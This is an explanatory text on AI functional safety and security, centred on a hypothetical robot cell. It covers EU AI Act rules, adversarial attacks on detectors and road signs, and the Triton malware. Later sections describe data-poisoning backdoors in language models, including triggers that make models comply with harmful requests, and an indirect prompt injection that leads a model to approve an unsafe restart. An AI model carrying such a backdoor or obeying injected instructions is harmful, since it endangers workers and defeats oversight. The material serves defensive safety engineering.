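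The detector that stops the welding arm clearly qualifies, and the photo sorter does not. A model that plans the order of the welds is harder to classify. Its purpose is efficiency, but a bad plan could make the arm swing over a walkway. The definition does not mention other safeguards, so it is unclear whether a reliable limit switch would exclude the planner. Under TR 5469, designers would answer such questions by looking at the whole design.

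The AI Act's high-risk requirements then reach the five industries in different ways.

| Industry | Route for the high-risk requirements | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Directly, as part of the existing device assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Through additions to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| Cars and aircraft | The Commission takes them into account when it writes new sector rules | No common date |
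| Industrial plant | Directly for safety components in certain infrastructure, such as water, gas and electricity supply | 2 December 2027 |

The Omnibus postponed the 2027 date by 16 months and the 2028 date for medical devices by a year. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after the Official Journal published it, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports.

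The Omnibus's biggest change for the robot builder is that it moves machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act, and most of the Act does not apply directly to products in Section B. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that a manufacturer will not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those of the AI Act and provide a consistent level of protection. The Omnibus did not delay the Machinery Regulation, so manufacturers may have to follow it without these additions for about 18 months from January 2027.

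The wording for aircraft is weaker than for machinery. When the Commission adopts certain aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take the high-risk requirements "into account", whereas the machinery rules must ensure that the relevant requirements "are reflected". The Commission therefore has more freedom to adapt the requirements to aviation's existing approval system.

### What Article 15 requires

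Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The Omnibus left the article's wording unchanged. Providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. They must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example with backups or fail-safe plans. If the system keeps learning after sale, providers must control feedback loops in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs.

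For cybersecurity, providers must protect the system against outsiders who try to change its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components and adversarial inputs. The supplier of the X-ray arm might have to consider both a hospital visitor whose patterned shirt hides him from the detector and a hacker who replaces the model file.

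Article 15 gives no failure rate, because "appropriate" depends on the system's purpose, so the hazard analysis still has to supply the limit.

If a high-risk system also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets that act's conditions, the law presumes that it meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The presumption does not cover accuracy or robustness. It also does not apply to the X-ray supplier's product, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices covered by the EU's device laws.

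A provider that lawfully sells the first unit of a product model before the high-risk rules apply may keep selling that model afterwards without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. This spares manufacturers from redesigning products they have already had assessed. It could also discourage a supplier from improving an old detector, if retraining it to recognise crouching people counted as a significant change.

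### Why the rules differ

Some of the differences make engineering sense. The welding robot can reach a safe state in half a second by stopping. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may create a new danger, shutting down a chemical plant may take hours and carry its own risks, and an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land. A safety function in an aircraft must therefore often keep working after a fault, while the robot's designers can make most faults stop the arm.

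People's ability to compensate for failures also varies by industry. Airline pilots practise emergencies in simulators, and plant operators monitor their process around the clock. A car driver may have had no special training and may be looking at a phone. ISO 26262 accounts for this difference through controllability, and EASA through its AI levels. The welding robot's technician knows the machine but has little chance to intervene if the arm is already moving towards her.

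The number of units in use affects how much evidence a manufacturer can collect. A million cars that each drive 400 hours a year accumulate 400 million hours annually. They would reach the 120 million hours required for the shared workstation's claim in less than four months, while a single plant running all year would need more than 13,000 years. This comparison overstates the cars' advantage, because their hours count only if conditions are similar. The public also bears the risk while the carmaker collects the evidence, and any fault in the model is present in every car.

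This evidence is only useful if manufacturers hear about failures. Airlines have to report serious incidents, and independent investigators publish their findings, but a robot that stops just short of a technician may leave no record outside the factory. The new machinery rules could improve reporting, because the Omnibus requires them to reflect the AI Act's articles on monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. For US and allied infrastructure, CISA encourages companies to share information about AI security incidents voluntarily, but those that fear embarrassment are unlikely to do so.

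However, engineering does not explain every difference between industries' requirements. Moving machinery from one section of Annex I to the other did not change how dangerous the welding robot was. The EU's stated reasons for the move were to avoid overlapping laws and to simplify the rules for the industry.

### One standard or several

Supporters of a common standard can point to problems that learned models share in every industry. The recitals of the Omnibus list bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. If the detector misses crouching people, it misses them in the car, the hospital and the factory. With a common standard, its maker could document the training data and test results once, and people in other industries could learn from a failure in one.

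ISO/PAS 8800 and the AI Act also define AI differently. Nolte and colleagues note that ISO/PAS 8800 covers only models that human knowledge does not completely define. They read the AI Act's definition as broad enough to include any sufficiently complex system of hand-written rules, though one of the Act's recitals is meant to exclude systems that only execute rules written by people. A carmaker might therefore have to argue about whether conventional braking software is AI before it can decide which rules apply.

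The case for separate standards is that a missed detection has different consequences in each industry. A common standard strict enough for aircraft could make a detector behind a light curtain needlessly expensive, while relaxing the standard to suit that detector would be dangerous in an aircraft. Specialised authorities also know their industry's hazards and the people who work with them. An aviation inspector knows how pilots respond to warnings, but may have no experience of loading bays.

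These arguments support dividing the work between a common standard and industry standards. The common standard could specify how the detector's maker labels images, counts independent tests and reports miss rates for each posture and type of lighting. Industry standards could then set the permitted miss rate and specify what the machine must do after a fault. IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 already have a similar relationship, and ISO plans a comparable structure within its automotive series.

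The hardest part is connecting the two, which requires showing that the detector's measured performance is good enough for a particular robot or car. In the EU, the Omnibus requires the Commission to request standards that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and their sector's law together. The Omnibus sets no deadline for finishing these standards, and the EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because earlier standards were late.

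## How attacks on AI systems cause safety failures

The miss rates in the earlier calculations apply to a detector that nobody is trying to fool. Someone who wants the robot's arm to keep moving can tamper with the detector at almost any point in its lifecycle. The hazardous event is then the same as in an accident, but the failure comes about differently, and the calculated probabilities do not apply to it in the same way. As before, the figures for the robot cell are only illustrative.

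### Why accident probabilities do not cover attacks

The detector's overall miss rate is an average over conditions such as daylight and dusk, weighted by how often each occurs. A condition in which the detector misses almost everyone adds little to this average if it rarely occurs. An attacker looks for such a condition and creates it. Under attack, the relevant figure is therefore the highest miss probability the attacker can cause, however rare the condition is in normal operation.

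Suppose the detector is the only means of stopping the arm and misses one person in 5,000. A former employee finds a printed pattern that makes the detector overlook anyone standing near it, and tapes the pattern to the cell wall. The detector passed its 15,000 test entries because none included the pattern, but now it misses everyone. With one entry every two years and a 0.1 probability that the person fails to escape, the expected harm rises from 10⁻⁵ to 0.05 a year, 5,000 times the tolerable frequency.

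A light curtain would reduce this to 5 × 10⁻⁵ if the attacker does not tamper with it. But someone who can reach the cell wall can probably also reach the curtain, so the two failures are no longer independent.

The team cannot easily estimate how often attacks will happen either. It can use maintenance logs to estimate how often brackets jam, but not how often a dismissed employee will want revenge. If someone publishes the pattern, anyone can print it, and it may work on every robot that uses the same model.

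Tests with random disturbances do not show that a model can withstand crafted inputs. According to ISO/IEC, the types of model typically vulnerable to such inputs are generally robust against noise. Random noise is unlikely to produce the combination of small changes that misleads the model, whereas an attacker can search for it systematically. The detector might find people in thousands of grainy images and still miss a person in a sharp image that contains the attacker's pattern.

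The team still needs the accident figures because they remain valid for accidents. According to IEC, the third edition of IEC 61508 requires developers to consider security in the hazard and risk analysis, but sets no other requirements for malicious acts. It refers readers to separate security standards, the IEC 62443 series and the ISO/IEC 27000 family.

### NIST's classification of attacks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely used taxonomy of attacks on AI. Its 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of learning, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It distinguishes predictive AI, such as the person detector, from generative AI, such as a language model.

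The taxonomy lists three attacker goals for predictive AI. An integrity violation makes the model give the output the attacker wants, such as "no person". An availability breakdown prevents others from using the system reliably and in time. A privacy compromise reveals information about the training data or the model. For generative AI, the taxonomy adds misuse, in which the attacker gets around restrictions on what the model will do.

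Integrity violations are the most obvious danger in the robot cell, but an availability attack can also injure someone. In an energy-latency attack, the attacker sends inputs that make the model use much more computation than usual. If this delays the stop signal by a quarter of a second, a person walking towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second gets 40 centimetres closer. Every output may still be correct, so a test that measures only accuracy would not reveal the problem.

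An attacker's knowledge of the system ranges from full ("white-box") to little or none ("black-box"). A black-box attacker can still develop an input on a public model and try it on the real one. ISO/IEC warns that such inputs often work across different models, and that collections of ready-made models make this easier. Tests on commercial cars, described below, suggest that these inputs transfer less reliably to finished products.

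Vassilev and colleagues leave conventional attacks on computers and networks to other taxonomies, so a team cannot use theirs as a complete list of threats to the robot. They also point out that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the mathematical proofs of security under stated conditions that modern cryptography often has. The evidence for most defences is experimental, and a new attack may defeat them.

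### What an attacker can reach at each stage

The table applies these ideas to the lifecycle of the detector. It adds stages that the taxonomy does not treat separately, such as retirement.

| Stage | What an attacker can reach | What changes | Possible hazardous event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | Hazard analysis, supplier list | Nothing yet, but the attacker learns which safeguards matter | None directly |
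| Design and development | Ready-made models, software libraries, images, labels | The model acquires hidden behaviour | The arm hits someone wearing a certain badge |
| Verification and validation | Test images and results | The approval rests on false evidence | The arm hits a crouching technician whom the detector never recognised |
| Deployment | Model file, settings | The installed version differs from the tested one | The arm keeps moving whoever enters |
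| Operation | Camera view, network, messages | Misleading inputs reach an unchanged model | The arm stops too late or restarts too early |
| Re-evaluation | New images, update channel | A new version acquires the attacker's behaviour | The arm hits someone whom the old version would have detected |
| Retirement | Old controller, footage, passwords | The attacker obtains a copy of a model that other sites still use | An arm hits someone in another factory |

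During development, the attacker may not need access to the company. He could put malicious code into a ready-made model or a public software library and wait for the company to download it. He could also poison the training data by adding images that teach the model to ignore people who wear a certain badge. This creates a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker usually has to act twice to use a backdoor, in this case by changing the training data and later bringing the badge into the cell. A targeted poisoning attack requires access only to the training data, because the attacker chooses in advance which inputs the model will get wrong.

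Careful labelling may not expose poisoned images. In a "clean-label" attack, the attacker alters images but doesn't control their labels, so each altered image may still be labelled correctly. Having several people label the same images would then reveal no labelling errors.

At deployment, a small change in the settings can do as much damage as a new model file. In the earlier example with two bell curves, raising the threshold from 2.5 to 5.2 would make the detector miss one person in five instead of one in 5,000, without changing the learned parameters. False alarms would almost disappear, so the operators might mistake the attack for an improvement.

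Language models give attackers another route, because they receive instructions and information in the same form. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that the model will read. In the earlier example of a language model that reads technicians' messages and decides when the robot may restart, this material could be a supplier's service report. The model may then follow the hidden instruction and approve a restart while a technician is still inside. The attacker can do this without a password for the robot if he can get his text into the model's input.

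Stealing the model harms nobody immediately, but it lets an attacker search for failures on his own computer, where the factory cannot detect him. If each random input had a one in 5,000 chance of causing a failure, he would have a 63% chance of finding at least one in 5,000 attempts. A systematic search can be much faster. NIST's taxonomy classifies model extraction as a privacy attack, but it can also lead to an injury if the attacker uses a failure he found against the robot.

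Retiring a robot also creates security risks. A company that sells an old controller without erasing its memory may give the buyer the model, pictures of the robot cell and passwords that still work. The retired robot can no longer injure anyone, but this information could endanger other sites. A safety analysis that ends when the arm loses power would miss that danger.

### Attacks on road signs

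In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017; conference version 2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues describe the best-known physical attack on a vision model. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that a model would read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. To a passer-by, the stickers looked like graffiti or abstract art.

They first photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. With the most effective stickers, the model gave the attackers' chosen answer in all 15 photographs. They then filmed the sign with a smartphone from a car approaching from about 250 feet away at up to 20 mph, and checked every tenth frame. The attack succeeded in 84.8% of these frames, while the model recognised the sign without stickers in every frame. Against a second model, the attack worked in 80% of the photographs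 and 87.5% of the video frames.

The experiment showed that a fixed object could mislead a model as a moving camera viewed it from different distances and angles. It did not show that a car would drive through a stop sign. Eykholt and colleagues had built both models and had full access to them. They also cropped each image by hand, so the models only had to classify the signs, not find them. When the cropping was less exact, the rate at which the models gave the chosen wrong answer fell to 70% for the first model and 60% for the second.

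Two years later, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign reader. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, then tested how widely such attacks work. They rented or borrowed four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 and tried to prevent them from detecting stop signs and 25 mph signs. They used three published methods, including that of Eykholt and colleagues, and developed the stickers on two public AI models because they could not inspect the cars' software.

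This gave 30 combinations of method, public model, car and sign, each tested in three drives past the sign. The attack never worked in 28 combinations and worked every time in the other two. Both of those involved stop signs and the same car, and one used the method of Eykholt and colleagues. The overall success rate was about 7%, compared with an average of 52% reported in the original papers for attacks transferred between models.

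Three runs are few, since an attack that works half the time would still fail all three in one case out of eight. The tests also took place at 5 mph on a sunny car park roof. The measure of success was whether the car displayed the sign to the driver, and a missing dashboard symbol is less serious than a failure to brake.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory partly explains the low rate. Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had passed it, even when the researchers showed it for one second and then hid it for a minute. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, whereas an attack that makes the car report a nonexistent sign has to work only once. Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car that the attacks fooled remembered stop signs, and the car without this memory resisted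 every attack.

The robot's controller could have a similar memory and, once it detects a person, keep the arm still until they have left the cell. Suppose an attack hides a person in 90% of images, and the camera takes ten images of her. The attack would hide her in all ten only 35% of the time if the images were independent, but probably more often because they are not. The same memory would also let an attacker stop the arm with a single false detection.

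### An experiment with poisoned documents

Researchers mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested how much training data an attacker has to control to poison a large language model (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker needs a certain percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they learn from more text.

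Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The backdoor was meant to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared, and then produce gibberish. They measured success by how much less predictable the text became after the trigger.

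The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text, so a developer gains little assurance from knowing that nearly all of its data is clean.

The result supports only a narrow conclusion about functional safety. Gibberish is easy to notice, and a controller can treat an unreadable answer as a refusal to restart the robot. The experiment did not test whether 250 documents could teach a model something less obvious, such as approving a restart only when a certain phrase appears. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data.

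They also did not test whether backdoors from this first phase of training survive the later phases, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In a smaller experiment, a backdoor made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. They did not demonstrate a complete attack on a finished product.

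A separate set of tests was closer to what the AI community means by safety. The researchers poisoned the data for fine-tuning, a later and much smaller round of training, so that two existing models would comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But refusing a harmful request is different from stopping a machine, and none of the models controlled equipment. They all processed text, so 250 is not an estimate of how many images someone would need to poison the person detector.

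### Triton, an attack without AI

An attacker can disable a safety function even when no learned model is involved. In 2017, the Triton malware reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia. These controllers were separate from the ordinary control system and were designed to halt the process if it became dangerous.

*Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia et al., 2022) reports that the attackers had been in the company's office network for at least a year before they reached the safety system. The company had not separated its networks properly. The malware could read and replace the programs on a controller, and it was disguised as the manufacturer's software for analysing logs.

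A physical key on these controllers can block new programs. According to Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*, some of the refinery's controllers were nevertheless running in program mode. The attackers chose one that served sulphur recovery and burner management.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises the US indictment of a Russian programmer, which alleges that the attackers wanted the refinery to run unsafely while appearing to work normally. Instead, the malware caused a fault, and the safety system shut the refinery down twice. No court has tested these allegations, but the shutdowns are well documented. Nobody was hurt, though the company lost production and money.

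The refinery's support staff did not at first recognise the failure as an attack. Jeffries and colleagues report that the company called in security specialists only after the controllers had failed repeatedly. An engineer who expects only accidents may replace a part, restart the plant and give the attacker another chance. Miller, Brubaker and colleagues (2019) confirmed in *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* that the same attackers had broken into a second industrial facility.

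Triton shows that some attackers will spend more than a year trying to disable a safety function, even with no obvious way to make money from it. It also shows the value of an exact specification, because the controller could detect that its program had failed a check. A robot can check in the same way whether someone has replaced its model file, but the check would pass if the approved file already contained a poisoned model.

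### How the threat depends on the application

The likelihood of an attack, like the required failure probability, depends on the application. Clause 8.5 of TR 5469 advises developers to consider the systems around the model, including the camera and any image processing, and to identify possible attackers and victims. The table applies this analysis to four uses of the detector.

| Use | Who can alter what the camera sees | Possible motive | Who could get hurt |
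|---|---|---|---|
| Photo sorter | The user | Curiosity | Nobody |
| Fenced robot cell | Technicians and others with access | Avoiding stops, revenge | The attacker or a colleague |
| Workstation shared with people | Anyone on the factory floor | Avoiding stops, sabotage | Any worker nearby |
| Pedestrian detection in a car | Anyone beside the road | Vandalism, attention, violence | Pedestrians and other road users |

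Network connections can change these entries. If the robot's supplier can replace the model over the internet, an attacker in another country may be able to do the same, and a fence won't prevent it. An attacker can't use this route on a car that never receives remote updates, but could still attack it through what its camera sees on a public street.

According to ISO/IEC, developers may in some cases omit protection if the only possible victims are also the possible attackers. For example, a technician might wear a patterned shirt that hides him from the detector that would otherwise stop a robot arm. Because he endangers only himself, the company might decide not to harden the detector's model against such shirts. It still has to treat the shirt as foreseeable misuse in its hazard analysis, because production targets may give technicians a reason to wear it. The exemption no longer applies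 if he brings an apprentice into the robot cell who relies on the detector and wears the same shirt without knowing what it does.

### Analysing hazards and threats together

Safety and security specialists often work separately, with different standards and vocabularies. The third edition of IEC 61508 refers to IEC TR 63069 for coordination between them. Under this technical report, the specialists should keep separate assessments but exchange results and resolve conflicts. Security measures should protect the safety functions, safety measures should not weaken security, and the two sets of measures should be compatible. According to BSI, the planned specification TS 22440 will also include general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system.

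STPA-Sec integrates the two analyses more closely. It extends STPA, Nancy Leveson's method of hazard analysis. The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent, such as an injury or a long stop in production. It then draws the system as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback. For each command, the team asks when giving it, omitting it, giving it at the wrong time or ending it too soon would be dangerous. Finally, it looks for causes, both accidental and deliberate.

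In the robot cell, the detector and the controller send two important commands, "stop" and "restart". The table shows part of an analysis.

| Dangerous or costly behaviour | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|
| No stop when a person enters | The training images include nobody crouching | Someone poisons the images or alters the threshold |
| The stop comes too late | Another program overloads the computer | Someone floods the network or slows down the model |
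| Restart with a person inside | The detector loses sight of a technician behind the arm | Someone forges an "empty cell" message |
| Stop with nobody inside | Steam looks like a person | Someone holds up a life-size photograph |

The third row shows why joint analysis is useful. Working separately, safety engineers might improve the detector's view behind the arm while security engineers encrypt the message. Together, they might see that the controller should never restart the arm only because the detector reports an empty cell. If a technician has to leave the cell and press a button outside the fence, neither the blind spot nor the forged message can start the arm on its own.

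Starting from losses also helps with attacks that nobody has thought of, because the team can make a dangerous command harder to give without knowing every cause. However, it does little to identify which attacks are realistic. Safety engineers who do not know that hidden instructions can mislead a language model would leave them out of the list of causes. The analysis therefore still needs security specialists, and the team needs to update it when researchers discover new attacks.

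### When safety and security conflict

The last row of the table contains a conflict that better engineering cannot entirely remove. For safety, the arm should stop whenever the detector might have seen someone, but an attacker can exploit this by holding a photograph of a person up to the fence. If each restart takes ten minutes, the factory loses two hours of an eight-hour shift to twelve such stops, even though the safety function works correctly every time. The Triton attackers apparently did not want to shut the refinery down, but a competitor or an extortionist might have been satisfied with a shutdown.

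The company could make the controller ignore suspicious detections, such as a person who doesn't move. This would thwart the attacker, but the controller could then also ignore a technician who has fainted. A standstill in the robot cell hurts nobody, so the company should normally accept the lost production and find the person with the photograph. The choice is harder where stopping can be dangerous, as in a car on a motorway.

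An attacker who causes repeated stops can also disable the safety function indirectly. Workers may eventually bypass the detector to keep the line running, as they might after ordinary false alarms.

Disclosing a detector's weaknesses creates a different conflict. The robot's builder needs to know that the detector often misses crouching people at dusk, so that it can install lamps or choose another sensor. But an intruder who reads this in the manual learns when to enter and how to move. In most factories, withholding the information would be more dangerous, because far more people crouch to do their work, such as freeing a bracket, than to avoid detection.

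The conflict between safety and security that TR 5469 describes can also arise inside the model. For instance, training a detector to resist crafted patterns may make it slightly worse at finding ordinary people. If its miss rate rises from one in 5,000 to one in 4,000, the detector is harder to attack but no longer meets the limit for the robot cell. ISO/IEC gives no formula for such choices and leaves them to a wider assessment of whether the system is suitable. The robot's builder might compensate for the extra misses by adding a light curtain, which would also force an attacker to defeat two different devices.

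## Controls during design and data collection

Designers can remove some of these risks before they have a model. If the robot cell doesn't need a person detector, leaving it out avoids both the need to measure how often it misses crouching technicians and the risk that someone poisons its training data. If the cell does need one, the designers can still limit the harm a wrong output can do.

### Decisions before there is a model

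*Guidelines for secure AI system development*, by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), CISA and other partners, tells developers to make sure that AI is the most appropriate way to do the task. In the robot cell, the task is to protect technicians who squeeze past the conveyor to free jammed brackets. The builder could redesign the conveyor so that brackets jam less often, or close the gap beside it. In the earlier example, a higher fence cut entries to one every ten years, so the light curtain could meet the target without the detector. The builder might then decide that the detector's extra protection does not justify adding a camera, a computer and a network connection that someone could attack.

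A builder that still wants a detector can keep it out of the safety function, but some parts around it may still cause harm. Abbaspour and colleagues point out that many parts that support perception in cars, such as image preprocessing units and data pipelines, have no safety integrity level. The robot's computer might, for example, crop each camera image to save time. If the cropping removes the bottom edge, the model receives an image that no longer shows a crawling technician. The designers therefore have to trace everything the stop depends on, including software not usually considered AI.

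Developers also decide what the AI may read and command. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, requires them to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to work. The person detector needs access to one camera and one command, "stop". It should not be able to restart the arm or change its own threshold. Developers could limit a language model that handles technicians' messages to reading what they type at a terminal beside the cell and passing each restart request to a person.

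ETSI also requires developers to manage the risk from model functions that the system does not use. If the language model accepts photographs as well as text, an attacker might hide instructions in a picture. A text-only model would prevent this attack.

Narrow permissions do not help when the danger is a missing command. If the detector's computer crashes, it sends no "stop" command and the arm keeps moving. The designers can make the detector send a regular signal while it is running, and have the controller stop the arm when the signal ceases. This protects against a crash, but not against a running model that fails to detect a person.

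The equipment should be able to reach its safe state without the AI. A brake that closes by spring force when the power fails will stop the robot's arm whatever the model does. The gripper must also keep hold of its load without power. If the arm has already pinned someone against the fence, stopping it is not enough, and colleagues need a way to push it back by hand.

The builder should also plan how to continue production without the AI. Suppose it learns that its supplier has been offering the model with a backdoor for months. If it can lock the gap in the fence and run the cell behind the light curtain, it can investigate without hurry. But if every movement of the arm depends on the detector, it has to halt the line or keep using a model it no longer trusts.

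### What the security guidelines require

Three sets of guidance cover AI security across the lifecycle. The table compares what they contain for the design stage.

| Guidance | Status | Form | Content for the design stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, CISA and partners | Published in November 2023 | Recommendations | Check that AI suits the task, analyse threats, restrict the AI's actions, examine suppliers |
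| ETSI TS 104 223 and EN 304 223 | Specification published in April 2025; European standard adopted on 8 December 2025 | Numbered provisions with "shall" or "should" | Document the need and the risks, limit permissions, list all components, record where data came from |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Published on 14 October 2026 | Guidance | Descriptions of specific attacks, their consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate them |

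Twenty-three cybersecurity organisations had endorsed the 2023 guidelines when CISA (2023) announced them. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, ETSI's European standard builds on these guidelines and on a British code of practice. It also reinforces the principles of the earlier specification (ETSI, 2026). A new project should therefore start from the European standard. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The standard's "shall" requirements apply to companies that claim to meet it, and do not by themselves create a legal duty.

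ISO/IEC (2026) intend their new standard to help organisations understand, detect and mitigate threats specific to AI. An independent commentary, ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, counts at least a dozen types of attack in the standard, with about a page on each. An annex to the standard maps them to lifecycle stages and to the assets they affect, which would help the robot's builder check its own list. The commentary criticises the standard for largely disregarding accidents and insiders. Both matter in the robot cell, where a lens may get dirty or a technician may want fewer stops.

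This security guidance helps the builder find controls, but it cannot replace the hazard analysis, which determines how effective those controls have to be. NCSC places safety tests outside the scope of its guidelines. ETSI lets the operator choose controls based partly on their cost and the company's own tolerance for risk. That is reasonable if the worst outcome is a stolen photo collection, but a factory cannot decide by itself what risk of death its technicians should accept, and tests such as ALARP limit its freedom to reject a measure because of its cost.

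A fourth document, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is a draft European standard connected with the AI Act. It would give objective criteria for deciding whether a technical or organisational measure achieves a security goal. The draft entered its enquiry stage in May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027.

### From hazards to data requirements

The hazard analysis for a learned detector also has to determine which images the team collects. The automotive specification ISO/PAS 8800 divides the life of a data set into seven steps. The table applies them to the robot's detector, with illustrative examples.

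| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Safety analysis | Technicians often crouch beside the conveyor at dusk, and a model trained without such images may miss them |
| Requirements | The test set must contain 300 separate entries by crouching people at dusk, filmed from three metres above the floor |
| Design | The team chooses the volunteers, the camera positions and the labelling rules |
| Implementation | The team films the entries and labels the images |
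| Verification | A reviewer counts the entries and finds only 240 |
| Validation | A technician watches the films and says that people really hold a torch when they free a bracket |
| Maintenance | The factory buys new uniforms, and the team films them |

Verification shows whether the data meet the requirements, and validation can show that the requirements left something out. In this example, the team could have filmed all 300 entries and still had no picture of a technician with a torch.

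The requirement sets a minimum for one condition because training favours common cases. Another 100,000 images of people walking upright might raise the detector's average accuracy without improving its detection of the person beside the conveyor.

The team also has to keep training and test data apart. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, recommends training, development and evaluation sets that do not overlap. Randomly dividing video frames would not achieve this, because two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart could end up in different sets. The model would then be tested on frames nearly identical to those it was trained on. Keeping all frames of a given person, and all frames from a given filming day, in the same set avoids the problem.

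### Covering combinations of conditions

A data set may contain dusk, crouching people and reflective vests, but not all in the same scene. If the team considers three kinds of light, three kinds of clothing and three postures, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. Pairwise coverage requires only that each pair of values from different factors appear together in at least one scene, and nine scenes are enough for that.

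| Scene | Light | Clothing | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Daylight | Overalls | Standing |
| 2 | Daylight | Reflective vest | Crouching |
| 3 | Daylight | Heavy coat | Crawling |
| 4 | Lamps | Overalls | Crouching |
| 5 | Lamps | Reflective vest | Crawling |
| 6 | Lamps | Heavy coat | Standing |
| 7 | Dusk | Overalls | Crawling |
| 8 | Dusk | Reflective vest | Standing |
| 9 | Dusk | Heavy coat | Crouching |

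There are 27 pairs of values to cover, nine for each pair of factors. Each scene covers three of them, so the team needs at least nine scenes. The reduction in scenes grows with the number of factors. If the team adds a fourth factor, with three kinds of carried object, the number of combinations rises from 27 to 81, but nine well-chosen scenes can still cover every pair of values.

The nine scenes leave out 18 of the original 27 combinations, including a crouching technician in a reflective vest at dusk, although each pair of those conditions appears in the table. If the vest reflects a lamp into the camera only when its wearer crouches in poor light, the team will not discover this from these scenes. This combination may also be the most common one in real entries, if brackets tend to jam at the evening shift change and the factory requires vests. Pairwise coverage does not account for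 how often a combination occurs or how dangerous it is, so the team should add the combinations highlighted in the hazard analysis.

One film of each scene would provide little evidence. To support a claim of at most one miss in 100 for each scene, the team needs about 300 separate entries per scene without a miss, or 2,700 for the nine scenes. Testing all 27 combinations would take 8,100 entries. The team can film every combination a few times for training, but may have to limit the 300-entry tests to the most dangerous ones.

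### Checking labels and unusual images

Labellers need written rules before they start. Without them, if only a technician's hand shows behind the conveyor, one labeller may mark a person and another may not. The rules should count the hand as a person because the hazard analysis shows that the robot arm can crush it.

Having two people label each image independently, as in the TR 5469 example of a car's camera, catches many mistakes. If each labeller misses 2% of the people and their mistakes are independent, both miss the same person in only one case in 2,500. However, both will tend to miss a dark figure against a dark machine, so their mistakes are not independent in such cases. A random check of 10% of the images measures the overall quality of the labels but is poor at finding a few bad ones. If an attacker has changed ten labels, the check has a 35% chance of including none of them.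 Checking labels also cannot detect a clean-label attack, because the labels are correct.

Each image also needs a description of its light, clothing and posture so that the team can tell which combinations the dataset covers. The NSA recommends checking that such metadata are complete and consistent before training, and warns that an attacker may also alter them. If someone relabels 200 daylight images as dusk, the coverage table will appear complete even though the detector has learned little about dusk.

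NSA also recommends software that finds and removes statistically unusual images before training, since poisoned ones may stand out. For a safety function, automatic removal could delete images that the hazard analysis requires, such as those of a crawling technician in a heavy coat, because they are unusual too. A person should therefore check each flagged image before deleting it. NSA notes that reviewers can still miss subtle changes that look valid to people but affect the model.

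It also suggests adding so much clean data that the model "forgets" the poisoned samples, if there are few of them. Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments are evidence against relying on this, at least for language models.

### Origin, hashes and signatures

A record of origin lets the team trace an image back through everyone who handled it. For the detector, the record might show which camera took the image and when, who cropped it, and who labelled it. NSA recommends keeping such records in a signed database where people can add entries but cannot alter old ones. If someone permanently crops or resizes an image, the result becomes a new entry. If the team later discovers that an intruder controlled one labeller's computer in March, it can find every image that passed through that computer. For public data, ETSI recommends recording at least the source, such as the web address, and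 the time of download. The record cannot show whether an image was genuine when it entered the database.

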